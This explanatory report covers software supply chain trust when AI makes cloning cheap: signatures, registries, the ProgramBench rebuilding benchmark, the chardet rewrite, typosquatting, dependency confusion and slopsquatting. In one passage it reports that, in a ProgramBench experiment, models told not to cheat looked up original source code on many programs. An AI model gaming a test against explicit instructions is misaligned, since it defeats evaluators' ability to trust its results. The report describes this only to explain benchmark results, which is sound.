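# Software supply chain trust when AI makes applications cheap to copy and republish

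## How software reaches its users and what they trust on the way

The software supply chain is everyone and everything that handles a program between its author and the person who runs it. Few users meet the author, so they choose what to run based on a familiar name, a digital signature, a build record, an app store's review or a good reputation. Fraudsters have long published software under other people's names and logos, and AI models that write code now make it cheap to produce a convincing clone, a program made to look or behave like another. Whether each of these grounds for trust still holds when clones are cheap depends on what it establishes.

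Programmers write source code, text in a programming language, and a build turns it into the files people install. These may be a binary, a file of machine instructions that a processor can run but people can hardly read, or just a tidied bundle of the source text. Almost every program also needs dependencies, which are pieces of other people's software that do part of its work. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) cites an estimate by the company Synopsys that open-source components make up about 80% of the code in a typical codebase. A component's maintainers look after it and decide what goes into each release. They publish it as a package, a unit of reusable code, in a registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python), from which other programmers install it by name. App stores similarly distribute finished applications to the general public.

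### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-512, for example, turns a file of any size into 512 bits. The same file always produces the same hash, changing one character produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Users can therefore check that a download is the file they expected by comparing its hash with the expected one. This check depends on getting the expected hash from a trustworthy source. Someone who can replace a file on a website can usually also replace the hash printed beside it, and as Kalu and Davis point out, a matching hash gives no information about the publisher.

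Signatures fill part of that gap. A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file m, the owner computes its hash H(m) and combines it with the private key to produce a signature s. Anyone can then check s using the public key and H(m). The check succeeds only if the holder of the matching private key signed exactly that file. Code signing therefore shows which key was used to sign a file and that the file has not changed since. Identifying the key's owner also requires a certificate, a file that ties a public key to a name.

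### An npm package, from source to update

Express is a JavaScript framework for building websites. Its readme, which the security company Socket reproduces, lists TJ Holowaychuk as the original author and a technical committee among the people behind it. The source code is in a public repository on GitHub, a code hosting service. Every npm package contains a file called package.json, which gives the package's name, version and dependencies. According to npm's *Developers* guide, that name need not match the repository's, so a user who knows the project on GitHub still has to find out its npm name.

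A maintainer can release an npm package straight from a laptop with one command, which packs the project folder into a compressed archive and uploads it. By default, the archive includes nearly everything in the folder, even files that are not in the public repository, so reading the source on GitHub does not guarantee what the package contains. Users can browse the package itself, but GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) observed that this does not help them determine where it came from.

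npm's *Trusted publishers* guide describes the more careful route, trusted publishing. The maintainer registers one repository and one workflow file, a script that GitHub or its competitor GitLab runs on its own machines. The registry then accepts releases from that workflow using short-lived credentials, so the project no longer needs a long-lived publishing token that a thief could use. If the repository and the package are both public, npm also attaches build provenance, a signed record of the source code and build system that produced the file. Users can look up the matching entry in a transparency log, which is public and append-only. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes an optional feature that holds a release in a queue until a maintainer approves it. GitHub has owned npm since 2020, so a single company may host the source, run the build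 and operate the registry.

Once a version arrives, the registry adds its own signature. According to npm's *About registry signatures*, npm joins the package name, version and archive hash into one line and signs it with its key. This protects the package on its way to users, often through mirrors (copies of the registry kept elsewhere) or a company's internal proxy. But npm signs every package this way, including those published by impostors.

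Programmers install Express, and visitors to the finished website never learn that it is there. The programmer asks for "express" by name, and npm downloads it along with the 28 packages it declares as dependencies, by DepScope's count, and whatever those packages need in turn. npm records each package's exact version, download address and hash in a lock file, according to its *package-lock.json* page. Checking the registry's signatures takes a separate command. Until this year, packages could also run their own scripts during installation; GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm version 12 blocks dependencies' scripts unless the programmer allows them. Often an AI coding assistant now installs the packages instead. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested such assistants on research software and found that they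 opened the packages' trust declarations in fewer than one trial in a hundred.

A single install command can bring in code from many people the developer doesn't know. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) sampled 10,000 popular and active GitHub projects that use npm, with data up to September 2023. The median project declared 11 dependencies for its finished product and pulled in another 150 indirectly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects behind AI systems and found 11,508 indirect packages.

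Nobody has to approve each update. A package usually declares its dependencies as version ranges, so that "^1.2.0" accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. Express' *Now the Default on npm with LTS Timeline* (2025) reported that version 5.1.0 moved the last of Express's fixed dependencies to such ranges. The next fresh installation of Express therefore picks up any bug fix released within those ranges, and it would pick up a malicious release the same way. A lock file fixes the versions until someone regenerates it, but only for the finished application, because packages cannot pass their own locked versions on to the projects that use them.

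### A phone app, from source to update

Suppose a small company writes a weather app for Android. Its programmers combine their own code with other people's libraries, build an app bundle and sign it with an upload key. Google checks the signature to make sure the upload comes from the right developer, and the app goes through store review.

Google then generates the installable files from the bundle and replaces the developer's signature with its own, made with a separate app signing key that it holds on the developer's behalf. Google Play requires this arrangement except for apps created before August 2021, according to Android Developers' *Sign your app*. Google also offers developers additions at this stage, such as interface text translated by its Gemini models, according to its *Use Play App Signing*. The signature on the installed file therefore shows that Google approved it. If the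 developer loses its upload key, Google can reset it, so the most important thing for the developer to protect is its account with Google.

Android refuses to install any app without a signature. Before updating an app, it also checks that the new version's certificate matches the installed one's. A developer with a different key has to give the app a different internal identifier, and the phone then installs it as a separate app. This certificate check is a stronger guarantee of continuity than npm's registry signature, which comes from the same registry key whoever uploads the new version. The check doesn't protect the first installation, when the phone has no earlier certificate to compare.

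### Four questions

A user who wants to run the weather app, or a programmer who wants Express, needs to know whether it is the program they meant to get, who published it, whether the file is what that publisher built, and whether it is harmless. The answers are largely independent. For example, an impostor can sign an app properly and deliver it unaltered, and an intruder who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a harmful release under a well-known project's real name.

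Users care most about whether a program is harmless, which is also the hardest thing to establish. No general procedure can work out from a program's text everything it will do, and hardly anyone reads 150 packages. So people judge a program by who wrote it instead of inspecting it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, recommended much the same in his Turing Award lecture: "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software" (quoted in *DCI*, 2026, a proposal for scoring dependencies). This is sensible, but it also gives attackers a reason to impersonate trusted publishers, because users will then presume that the attackers' software is safe.

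| Mechanism | The program I meant? | Who published it? | What the publisher built? | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in a registry or store | Yes, if the user knows the exact name | No | No | No |
| Hash in a lock file | No | No | Only that the file matches the one recorded earlier | No |
| Registry's signature | No | No | Only that the file matches the one the registry received | No |
| Developer's signature | No | The holder of a certain key | Yes, unchanged since signing | No |
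| Build provenance | No | A certain repository and workflow | Yes, with a link to the source | No |
| Store review | In part | In part | No | In part |
| Reputation and polish | Weakly | Weakly | No | Weakly |

The limits listed in the right-hand column are publicly documented. For example, npm's documentation warns that provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code".

### Four kinds of clone

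An exact copy of a file has the same hash as the original, and the original signature stays valid wherever the file is hosted. This is why companies can safely install from a mirror.

A modified copy changes the original's code or files, perhaps to add a translation or hide malware. The change gives the copy a different hash and invalidates the original signature, so whoever republishes it has to sign it with another key. A phone that already has the genuine app will not accept the copy as an update.

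A reimplementation is new code that reproduces what an existing program does. Comparing files reveals little here, because the two programs may have hardly a line in common. In December 2025, the programmer Simon Willison described a friendly chain of reimplementations in *92 posts tagged “vibe-coding”* (Willison, 2025). He credited Emil Stenström with a Python program for reading web pages, then listed his own JavaScript version, an OCaml version by Anil Madhavapeddy and a Swift version by Kyle Howells. Howells used a coding agent and checked the result against a public set of tests.

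The last kind imitates only an application's appearance, with an icon, a name, some screenshots and a plausible first screen. There may be no working program behind it.

Copying, forking and reimplementing software are not dishonest in themselves. Express carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and republish the code as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. GitHub shows more than 23,000 forks of Express, which are copies that other people control, and a fork can grow into a respectable project with its own maintainers. Competitors also reimplement each other's features all the time. Impersonation means publishing software so that users take it for someone else's, and how the publisher made the copy hardly matters. An exact, harmless copy of a free program is an impersonation if its listing passes it off as the original author's release, while a rival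 that matches every function under its own name is ordinary competition. Automated comparison can measure how similar two programs are, but determining whether anyone is being fooled also requires looking at names and listings.

### Polish as evidence of good faith

The worry about AI and clones rests on the premise that a polished, working application used to take skilled people weeks or months to build. An honest developer could hope to earn back that investment over years of use, whereas a fraudster expected the store or registry to remove the program soon and so had less reason to make it. A polished application was therefore some evidence, though weak, that its developer was honest.

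The strength of polish as evidence of honesty depends on how much more common it is among honest programs than fraudulent ones. Suppose that 90% of honest programs look polished and only 10% of fraudulent ones do. Seeing polish then multiplies the odds that a program is honest by nine. If cheap tools let 90% of fraudulent programs look polished too, the multiplier falls to one and polish no longer helps distinguish the two, even though honest software has not got any worse.

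Willison (2026) writes in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* that a repository with a hundred commits (saved changes), a good readme and automated tests used to make him fairly sure that its author had taken care. He can now produce a repository like that in half an hour, and he cannot tell it from a carefully made one by looking, even among his own projects. He now wants to know whether somebody has used the software for a couple of weeks. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) interprets a survey about AI-written code contributions in a similar way, though it labels the interpretation post hoc: a fluent description no longer shows that the contributor understood the change.

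AI lowers the cost of copying applications in fewer cases than it may seem to. Anyone could already copy an open-source package for free, including its readme and tests, so polish was never much protection against exact or modified copies of public code. Labour costs did hinder impostors who had no code to copy and had to build a working program themselves.

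## How cheaply AI can now reproduce an existing application

An impostor who doesn't have a program's source code has to rebuild the program from its manual and its behavior, which any user can see. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine AI models could do this with 200 existing programs.

### Rebuilding 200 programs from the outside

The researchers, most of them at Meta, took open-source projects from GitHub, compiled each one into an executable, and removed the source code and the project's own tests. Each model worked as an agent, meaning it could run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. It received the executable, the instructions for using it and any sample files it could not reasonably make itself, such as images. It could run the executable on any input, but file permissions stopped it from reading the machine code, and it had no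 internet connection. It had six hours and 1,000 steps to write a replacement in any programming language.

Some of the programs are small command-line tools. Others are large and famous, such as the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The median project has 8,635 lines of code, 22 contributors and almost eight years of history.

A separate agent wrote the tests. It ran the original program on many inputs and recorded the text output, the files that changed and the exit code, a number that signals success or failure. A rebuilt program passes a test if it produces the same results on the same input. The model has no access to the tests. The median program has 770 of them. In a sample of 100 projects, they ran 80% of the original's lines of code on average, compared with 57% for the developers' own tests. Yang and colleagues also threw out any test that a dummy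 program could pass.

A program counts as fully resolved only if the rebuilt version passes every test, and as almost resolved if it passes at least 95% of them. With 770 tests, a copy can fail 38 and still be almost resolved. Full resolution is a strict standard. If a copy had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all 770 only 46% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real failures aren't independent, and one missing feature can fail many tests. The 95% standard can be too lenient. Yang and colleagues caution that even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, so a copy that passes 95% of tests may have fewer than 95% of its features working.

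The tests may also be unfair, because the agent that wrote them could read the source code and may have tested obscure behaviour that an outsider would never think to try. Yang and colleagues reply that a model can discover any expected behaviour by running the same command on the original program, and their audit found no test that used an undocumented option. But the model still has to guess which of countless inputs to try, so some failures probably come from incomplete exploration rather than an inability to write the program.

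### Scores and prices since May 2026

When the paper appeared on 6 May 2026, no model had fully resolved any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with six of the 200 programs (3%) almost resolved. The costs below are for six of the nine models.

| Model | Fully resolved | Almost resolved | Average cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | $11.38 |
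| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0% | 0% | $0.33 |
| GPT 5 mini | 0% | 0% | $0.03 |

These prices are per attempt, and most attempts failed. Opus 4.7's 200 attempts cost about $762 in total, or $127 for each of the six programs it almost resolved. A programmer might charge roughly that much for an hour or two, but the figure excludes the work of identifying those six copies. Opus 4.7 also did slightly better than Opus 4.6 at a third of the price.

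The record lasted less than a week. On 12 May, ProgramBench co-author Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had fully resolved a program. A day later, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 0.5% fully resolved (one program) and 13.5% almost resolved (27 programs).

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., October 2026) tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all 200 programs. It reports mean scores out of 1, which are not comparable with the share of programs almost resolved. A single Sol agent averaged 0.52 with minimal instructions and 0.58 when told to plan, write and then check its work. The best team of Sol agents averaged 0.64. The gains were largest on the easier programs. Scores for any one program typically differed by 0.06 to 0.11 between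 two runs of the same set-up, but the averages over all 200 were stable.

Teams cost three to seven times as much as a single agent. Samway and colleagues found that the extra agents were most useful for exploring the original program before coding began, and that cheap models could do this. One Sol agent with sixteen cheap explorers scored within 1.4 points (out of 100) of an all-Sol team and cost 70% less. Adding more agents to write code stopped helping after about four. For a capable model, much of the difficulty in rebuilding a program now seems to be finding out exactly what it does.

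An AI developer's safeguards can also limit what the public can do with a model. In June 2026, Anthropic screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity, and flagged prompts could go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, so those runs didn't measure Fable 5's own ability. Such filters might hinder someone cloning a closed program, but they would equally hinder a programmer writing an honest compatible replacement. Anthropic can also loosen or tighten them at any time.

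### Web apps, accounts and data

ProgramBench's programs run in a text terminal, and its tests check only their output. It therefore leaves out windows and buttons, online servers, user accounts and stored personal data, which are much of what most people mean by an app. The tests also don't measure speed or memory use, so a copy could pass them all while running far more slowly than the original.

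*ProgramDistill* (2026) tested how well models could rebuild interactive web apps that they could explore in a browser. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reproduced 59% of individual behaviours and 49% of cumulative workflows, in which one action builds on another. GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 33% and 21%. The October ProgramBench results also came from Sol, so they probably understate what the newest models can do. Rebuilding a whole web app took around 700 steps on average, compared with roughly 200 for filling in a missing part of one.

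Models score higher on a test that doesn't require them to match a particular original. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has them build web applications from a written specification, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 83.52%. One example is "Zeeter", essentially a Twitter clone, where users sign up, post short messages, follow each other and comment. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare their scores directly, but a loose likeness may well be enough for an impostor.

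Even a perfect copy of an app's screens would lack the service behind them. A copied messaging app has none of the user's friends on it, and a copied banking app can't move money in the real bank. These gaps protect users who expect the app to work for weeks. They do much less to protect users from an impostor who only wants their password, because the copy then needs little more than a convincing log-in screen. A score of 59% may therefore be more than enough for fraud, even if it is poor for a product.

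### Closed programs, altered copies and everything around the code

Public source code was already free to copy before AI could rebuild applications, so an impostor who wants to pass off an open-source package has no reason to rebuild it. Models took the same shortcut in a separate ProgramBench experiment, in which Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of AI judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of programs, and in most of those cases the model had looked up the original source. The judges disagreed with each other on about half of the programs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

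AI makes more difference to closed programs, whose developers distribute the executable but not the source code. An outsider copying such a program's behaviour is in much the same position as a model in ProgramBench. The benchmark may overstate how well models would do, though, because all 200 of its programs are open source and the models may have seen the code in training. Yang and colleagues checked for memorisation by making models use a different language from the original's, which should make recited code less useful. The two Opus models did noticeably worse, all three GPT models did slightly better and the rest hardly changed. Memorisation may therefore help some models, but it doesn't seem to explain the results as a whole.

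AI can also alter a closed-source program without rebuilding it. In *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 correctly made requested changes directly to compiled programs in 491 of 500 runs. Any such change invalidates the developer's signature, so the signature check described earlier still works. Defences that rely on programs being hard to alter without their source code become weaker.

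An application also comes with a website, a manual and someone who answers questions. The repository Willison described, which took half an hour to make, included a good readme and tests, and the same models can write help pages and reply to customers. An impostor can already copy an open-source package's code for free, so AI may help mainly by making these extras easier to produce.

Maintaining a copy can still be expensive. *The Chardet Controversy*, on the website of the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker, cites a Linux Foundation estimate that maintaining private forks costs an average of 5,160 hours of labour, or $258,000, per release cycle. AI may well reduce that cost too, but the rebuilt programs in ProgramBench look hard to maintain, since models tended to put everything in a few large files. John Yang, the benchmark's lead author, told Snorkel AI that a score of 80% with single-file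 Python programs would be meaningful, but that one could ask more of the models. Upkeep is a concern for honest publishers, but not for an impostor who expects the store to remove the listing within weeks.

### Clean rooms and the chardet rewrite

Programmers had a lawful way to rebuild other people's software long before AI. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) gives the best-known example, Compaq's 1982 clone of the IBM BIOS, the software that starts up a personal computer. One team studied the original and wrote a specification, and a second team wrote new code from the specification alone. This separation, known as a clean room, is evidence that the new code does not copy the old. Willison notes that this took teams of engineers weeks or months, and that coding agents can do a version of it in hours.

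In March 2026, a dispute arose over the Python package chardet, which works out a text's character encoding, the scheme that represents its letters as numbers. Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006, adapting code from Mozilla, and released it under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a copyleft licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same licence. Pilgrim withdrew from public life online in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has been responsible for every release since mid-2012.

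Blanchard had wanted a more permissive licence for years, partly because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the modules that come with every copy of Python. In 2021 he still thought he had no way to change the licence, according to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026). Then, in early March 2026, he released chardet 7.0.0, a complete rewrite made with Anthropic's Claude, under the permissive MIT licence. According to the release notes, it had the "same package name, same public API" (the commands through which other programs use a package). A reader's comment under Corbet's article, citing the release notes, says the new version was 30 times faster and raised accuracy on the project's test suite from 88.2% to 98.1%.

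Pilgrim reappeared within days to object. He argued that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because they had ample exposure to the original code and so had not worked in a clean room. He added that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

Blanchard conceded that he knew the old code well and that the rewrite lacked the traditional clean-room separation. But he regarded a clean room as a way to ensure that new code isn't derived from old code, and said he could show this by measurement instead. He had started in an empty repository, told Claude not to base anything on code under the LGPL or the stricter GPL, and reviewed all of the result. He then ran JPlag, a plagiarism detector for source code. Version 7.0.0 was at most 1.29% similar to the previous release, whereas other releases were around 80% to 93% similar to one another.

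Blanchard's account has two weak points. Willison noticed that the published plans for the rewrite show Claude did look at one file from the old code, a list of character sets and their properties. Claude was also very likely trained on chardet itself, which the second team in a clean-room rewrite is not supposed to have seen. The training-data objection is weaker for closed programs, because their source code is much less likely to be in a model's training data. An AI clean room may therefore be easiest to defend when it copies closed programs, whose owners are the most likely to sue.

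Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, saw no basis for concluding that the LGPL had to cover the new version. He wrote that nobody had identified any copyrightable material that survived from the old version, or offered another workable theory of how the release broke the licence. He was speaking for himself, not for the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the licences, and said he would not have chosen the MIT licence. Willison leaned towards Blanchard's side but found both sides credible.

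The rewrite has stayed, but Blanchard later replaced its MIT licence with 0BSD, which doesn't even require people to keep a copyright notice. *The Chardet Controversy* describes this as an attempt to sidestep the question of whether anyone can hold copyright in AI-generated code. The change does not address Pilgrim's complaint, which was about copyright in the old code. Corbet expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive and might not work.

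For people who install chardet, the licence may matter less than the replacement of the package's code. Any project that depends on chardet without an upper version limit will get the rewritten code at its next fresh installation. The name, registry listing and lead maintainer are unchanged, but almost all of the code is new. Blanchard announced the rewrite openly, and it seems to have improved the package. But a less scrupulous maintainer could replace the code behind a familiar name just as completely, so users can infer from the name, at best, who controls the listing.

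### Copyright covers the code and trademark covers the name

Copyright protects the way a program is written, not what it does. A competitor may therefore reproduce a program's functions in new code, and the legal argument is about whether that code is new. Trademark law deals with whether names and logos mislead people about where a product comes from.

A clone can infringe copyright without infringing a trademark, and vice versa. Someone who copies a closed program's code and sells it under a new name infringes copyright, but doesn't mislead customers about whose brand they are buying. If someone copies Express within the terms of its licence but lists the copy as the official release, the copying is legal but the listing is false. The listing would still be false if they had rewritten Express from scratch.

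*The Chardet Controversy* treats chardet's name as a separate issue that most people missed. Releasing the rewrite under the old name could confuse users about what they were getting. But trademarks indicate the source and quality of a product, and after more than a decade of Blanchard's work, what people know as chardet may be as much his as anyone's, so he may effectively control the name. Corbet thought far fewer people would have minded if Blanchard had published the same code under a different name, such as "detectchar".

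Users want to know whether a program comes from the people they think it does, and trademark law addresses this more directly than copyright law. But it is little help when someone installs a program, because the trademark owner usually has to notice the fake and complain, and by then some people may have installed it. Neither kind of protection guarantees that a program is harmless.

### Why comparing code catches fewer clones

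Tools like JPlag break each program into tokens, small units such as "start of a loop" or "assign a value", and look for long runs of tokens that match. Renaming variables or changing the layout doesn't affect the matches, because the tokens leave out those details. Researchers have used similar matching to find repackaged phone apps. This method works well when copying takes much less effort than rewriting, because a dishonest copy will then usually contain large pieces of the original.

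AI removes much of that effort. Corbet notes that a model can easily reimplement code in a different style, so that a similarity checker classifies it as entirely new. He adds that a low score doesn't settle whether the new code derives from the old. If a model translated chardet into Lisp, the two versions would look nothing alike, yet most people would agree that one came from the other. Blanchard's 1.29% is good evidence against wholesale copying of the text, but much weaker evidence that he and Claude drew nothing from the original.

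ProgramBench shows that programs with similar behaviour can have very different code. Yang and colleagues compared 207 rebuilt programs that passed at least 75% of their tests with the originals. The rebuilt programs had a median of 1,173 lines of code in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. Those built by the four models that the researchers examined more closely had 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals. Across all runs, successful or not, models chose the original's programming language 50% of the time. When GPT-5.5 solved its first program, according to Lieret, it used C at one effort setting and Python at another.

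A high similarity score is still useful evidence of copying, because two programs rarely share long stretches of code by accident. A low score is much weaker evidence of separate origins than it used to be. Matching will still catch careless impostors who republish someone else's files, but it will miss those who spend a few dollars on a rewrite.

Comparing behaviour would catch some of the clones that code matching misses. ProgramBench's tests could be used for this, since a program that passes 95% of another's tests is very likely an imitation of it. But honest replacements are also meant to imitate the original. Chardet 7.0.0, for example, was supposed to behave like its predecessor so that other programs could switch without changes. Labelling code as AI-written would not separate honest copies from dishonest ones either, because both kinds of author use the same tools.

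## Package names: typosquatting, dependency confusion and names invented by AI

Comparing code does not reliably expose an impostor, so programmers mostly go by a package's name. When a programmer asks for "express", the package manager (the tool that fetches and installs packages) looks up the name in a registry. The record under that name lists the published versions and where to download them. The package manager picks the newest version the project allows, downloads it, checks its hash against the one in the record and unpacks it, without checking who the publisher is.

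Registries generally give a name to whoever claims it first. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Programmers therefore have to rely on another source, such as the project's website or a colleague, to know that "express" is the Express project's package. An impostor can benefit if the programmer gets the name slightly wrong, if the package manager takes the package from the wrong registry, or if the programmer uses a name that an AI model made up.

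### Typosquatting

Typosquatting means registering a package name that resembles a trusted one so that people install it by mistake. For his bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Nikolai Tschacher measured how well this works. He uploaded packages with names similar to those of popular ones to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the Ruby registry. When installed, each package sent a notice to his server and displayed a warning that the user had probably installed the wrong package.

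According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, his packages ran 45,334 times on 17,289 machines between November 2015 and January 2016. Nearly nine in ten of those machines used PyPI, based on the breakdown in Edge's *Typosquatting in package repositories* (2016). Edge also reports that 43% of the installers had administrative rights, which would have let a malicious package change almost anything on the computer.

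Tschacher counted programs that ran, which is better evidence of human error than download counts because mirrors and security scanners also download new packages automatically. William Bengtson of the software company HashiCorp later registered lookalike names on PyPI to keep them away from attackers. Those packages were downloaded more than 540,000 times in a couple of years, according to Meyers and Tozer in *Bewear! Python Typosquatting Is About More Than Typos*. An unknown share of the downloads were automated, so the total doesn't show how many people made a mistake.

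Meyers and Tozer also gathered the 40 typosquatting attacks they could find on PyPI between 2017 and 2020. Sixteen relied on misspellings, such as "urlib3" for the popular package urllib3, and twenty-six relied on confusion about the right name, such as "nmap-python" for python-nmap. Two of the attacks relied on both. Careful typing doesn't prevent the second kind, because the programmer types exactly the name they have in mind. Sonatype's *Beyond Typos* found that 91% of the confirmed malicious packages in the security company's own data had plausible variants of real names, and 9% had misspelt ones. Sonatype's variants include imitations of companies' internal package names, so its categories don't match Meyers and Tozer's exactly.

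### Measuring how close two names are

Tools that look for typosquats often use edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. For two names a and b, let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of a and the first j characters of b. Then d(i, 0) = i, d(0, j) = j, and for everything else

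d(i, j) = min[ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c ],

where c is 0 if the i-th character of a is the same as the j-th character of b, and 1 if it isn't. The first option deletes a character, the second inserts one, and the third either keeps a matching character for free or substitutes a different one. The edit distance is the value of d once i and j have reached the ends of both names.

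Inserting one "l" turns "urlib3" into "urllib3", so their distance is 1. Swapping two neighbouring letters adds 2 to the distance, because this version of the measure has no separate operation for a swap. For example, "reqeusts" is 2 away from the real package "requests".

All the misspelling attacks that Meyers and Tozer found were within two edits of their targets, so a simple filter would have flagged every one. The confusion attacks were one to 13 edits away. A filter loose enough to catch them all would be useless, since most short names are within 13 edits of each other.

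Even a tight filter raises many false alarms. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) examined pairs of npm packages with similar names and judged most of them benign. Some had similar names by coincidence, some did similar jobs, and some were honest forks. Nine of the benign pairs also had similar files, so comparing their contents would not have shown that they were benign. The study concluded that comparing pairs of short names to find typosquats is "bound to be fruitless".

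### Dependency confusion

Many companies keep their internal packages in a private registry and get everything else from a public one. Dependency confusion happens when a package manager installs a public package in place of a private one with the same name, even though the programmer typed the correct name.

The security researcher Alex Birsan described the problem in February 2021. He had published test packages on public registries under names that companies used internally, and his code ran inside more than 35 of those companies. Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) lists Microsoft, Apple, PayPal, Shopify, Netflix, Tesla, Yelp and Uber among them. Birsan earned $130,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay people for reporting security flaws. Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies* notes that the companies'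 systems fetched his packages automatically, without anyone mistyping a name.

The fault lay in how package managers choose between two registries. Willison, in *10th February 2021* (2021), highlighted a setting in pip, Python's package manager, that adds a second registry to the usual one. Pip then checks both and installs whichever package has the highest version number. Publishers choose their own version numbers, so a high number doesn't show where a package came from. Registry signatures don't help either, because the public registry signs the impostor's package too.

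Others soon copied Birsan. Sonatype's *Why are Dependency Confusion Attacks Not Going Away?* counted more than 10,000 imitations on npm and PyPI in the following weeks, some from activists who wanted to publicise the problem and some from criminals. Records of malicious packages are still hard to interpret because they include researchers' tests. According to an episode summary from the research group OpenSourceMalware, bug-bounty researchers accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, a public vulnerability database, between October 2024 and January 2025.

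In the largest recent case, the security company CloudSEK counted 993 malicious npm packages and matched 850 of them, by the start of their names, to internal software at T-Bank, a Russian financial group formerly called Tinkoff. Many names contained internal service paths that nobody would plausibly guess. The malware also checked whether it could reach the bank's private package repository, and stopped if it couldn't. The case had first become public in August 2026, when OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* described packages whose names "appear to" be AI inventions or random misspellings. It gave no evidence that a model had produced any of them.

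CloudSEK's evidence is much stronger, particularly the check for the bank's own repository, and points to dependency confusion aimed at one company. The Hacker News (2026) also reported a suspected link to an earlier dependency-confusion campaign from April. A count of AI-related attacks based on headlines would have included hundreds of packages with no demonstrated connection to AI.

### How often AI models invent package names

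Slopsquatting is the registration of a package name that AI models have invented and recommend. A language model generates package names as it generates any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, so it can produce a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, carried out the first large study of package names invented by AI. They gave 16 models two sets of programming requests, one from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and one that a model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. To identify the packages each sample needed, the researchers collected any install commands in it and asked the same model to list the required packages, once from the code and once from the original request. They then compared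 the package names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% referred to packages that didn't exist, including 205,474 different invented names. On average, invented names made up 5.2% of mentions by commercial models and 21.7% by open-source models. The true rates may be slightly higher, because some existing packages on the lists may have been squats on invented names.

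The researchers also picked 500 requests that had led to an invented name and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Names that recur are more useful to an attacker, because later users are unlikely to see a name that a model invents only once. However, 81% of the invented names came from only one of the 16 models.

In April 2026, Churilov repeated the study on five newer models, using the same requests. He read package names from install commands and import statements instead of asking the model for a list, so the comparison with the 2024 figures is only approximate.

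| Models | Invented share of package mentions |
|---|---|
| Open-source models in Spracklen and colleagues, average | 21.7% |
| Commercial models in Spracklen and colleagues, average | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |

The biggest change is that DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), now does about as well as the commercial ones. The commercial models have hardly improved on GPT-4 Turbo's rate of 3.59% in the older study. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates about a quarter higher, mainly because he had counted some real Python module names as invented packages. The module that programmers import can have a different name from the package that contains it.

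Churilov also found 104 names that all five models invented. They make up under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but 42% of the mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). So although most invented names are rare, a small group comes up often, whichever company's model the programmer uses. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned from the same tutorials, which call a package by an informal name, or that they may apply the same naming conventions too broadly.

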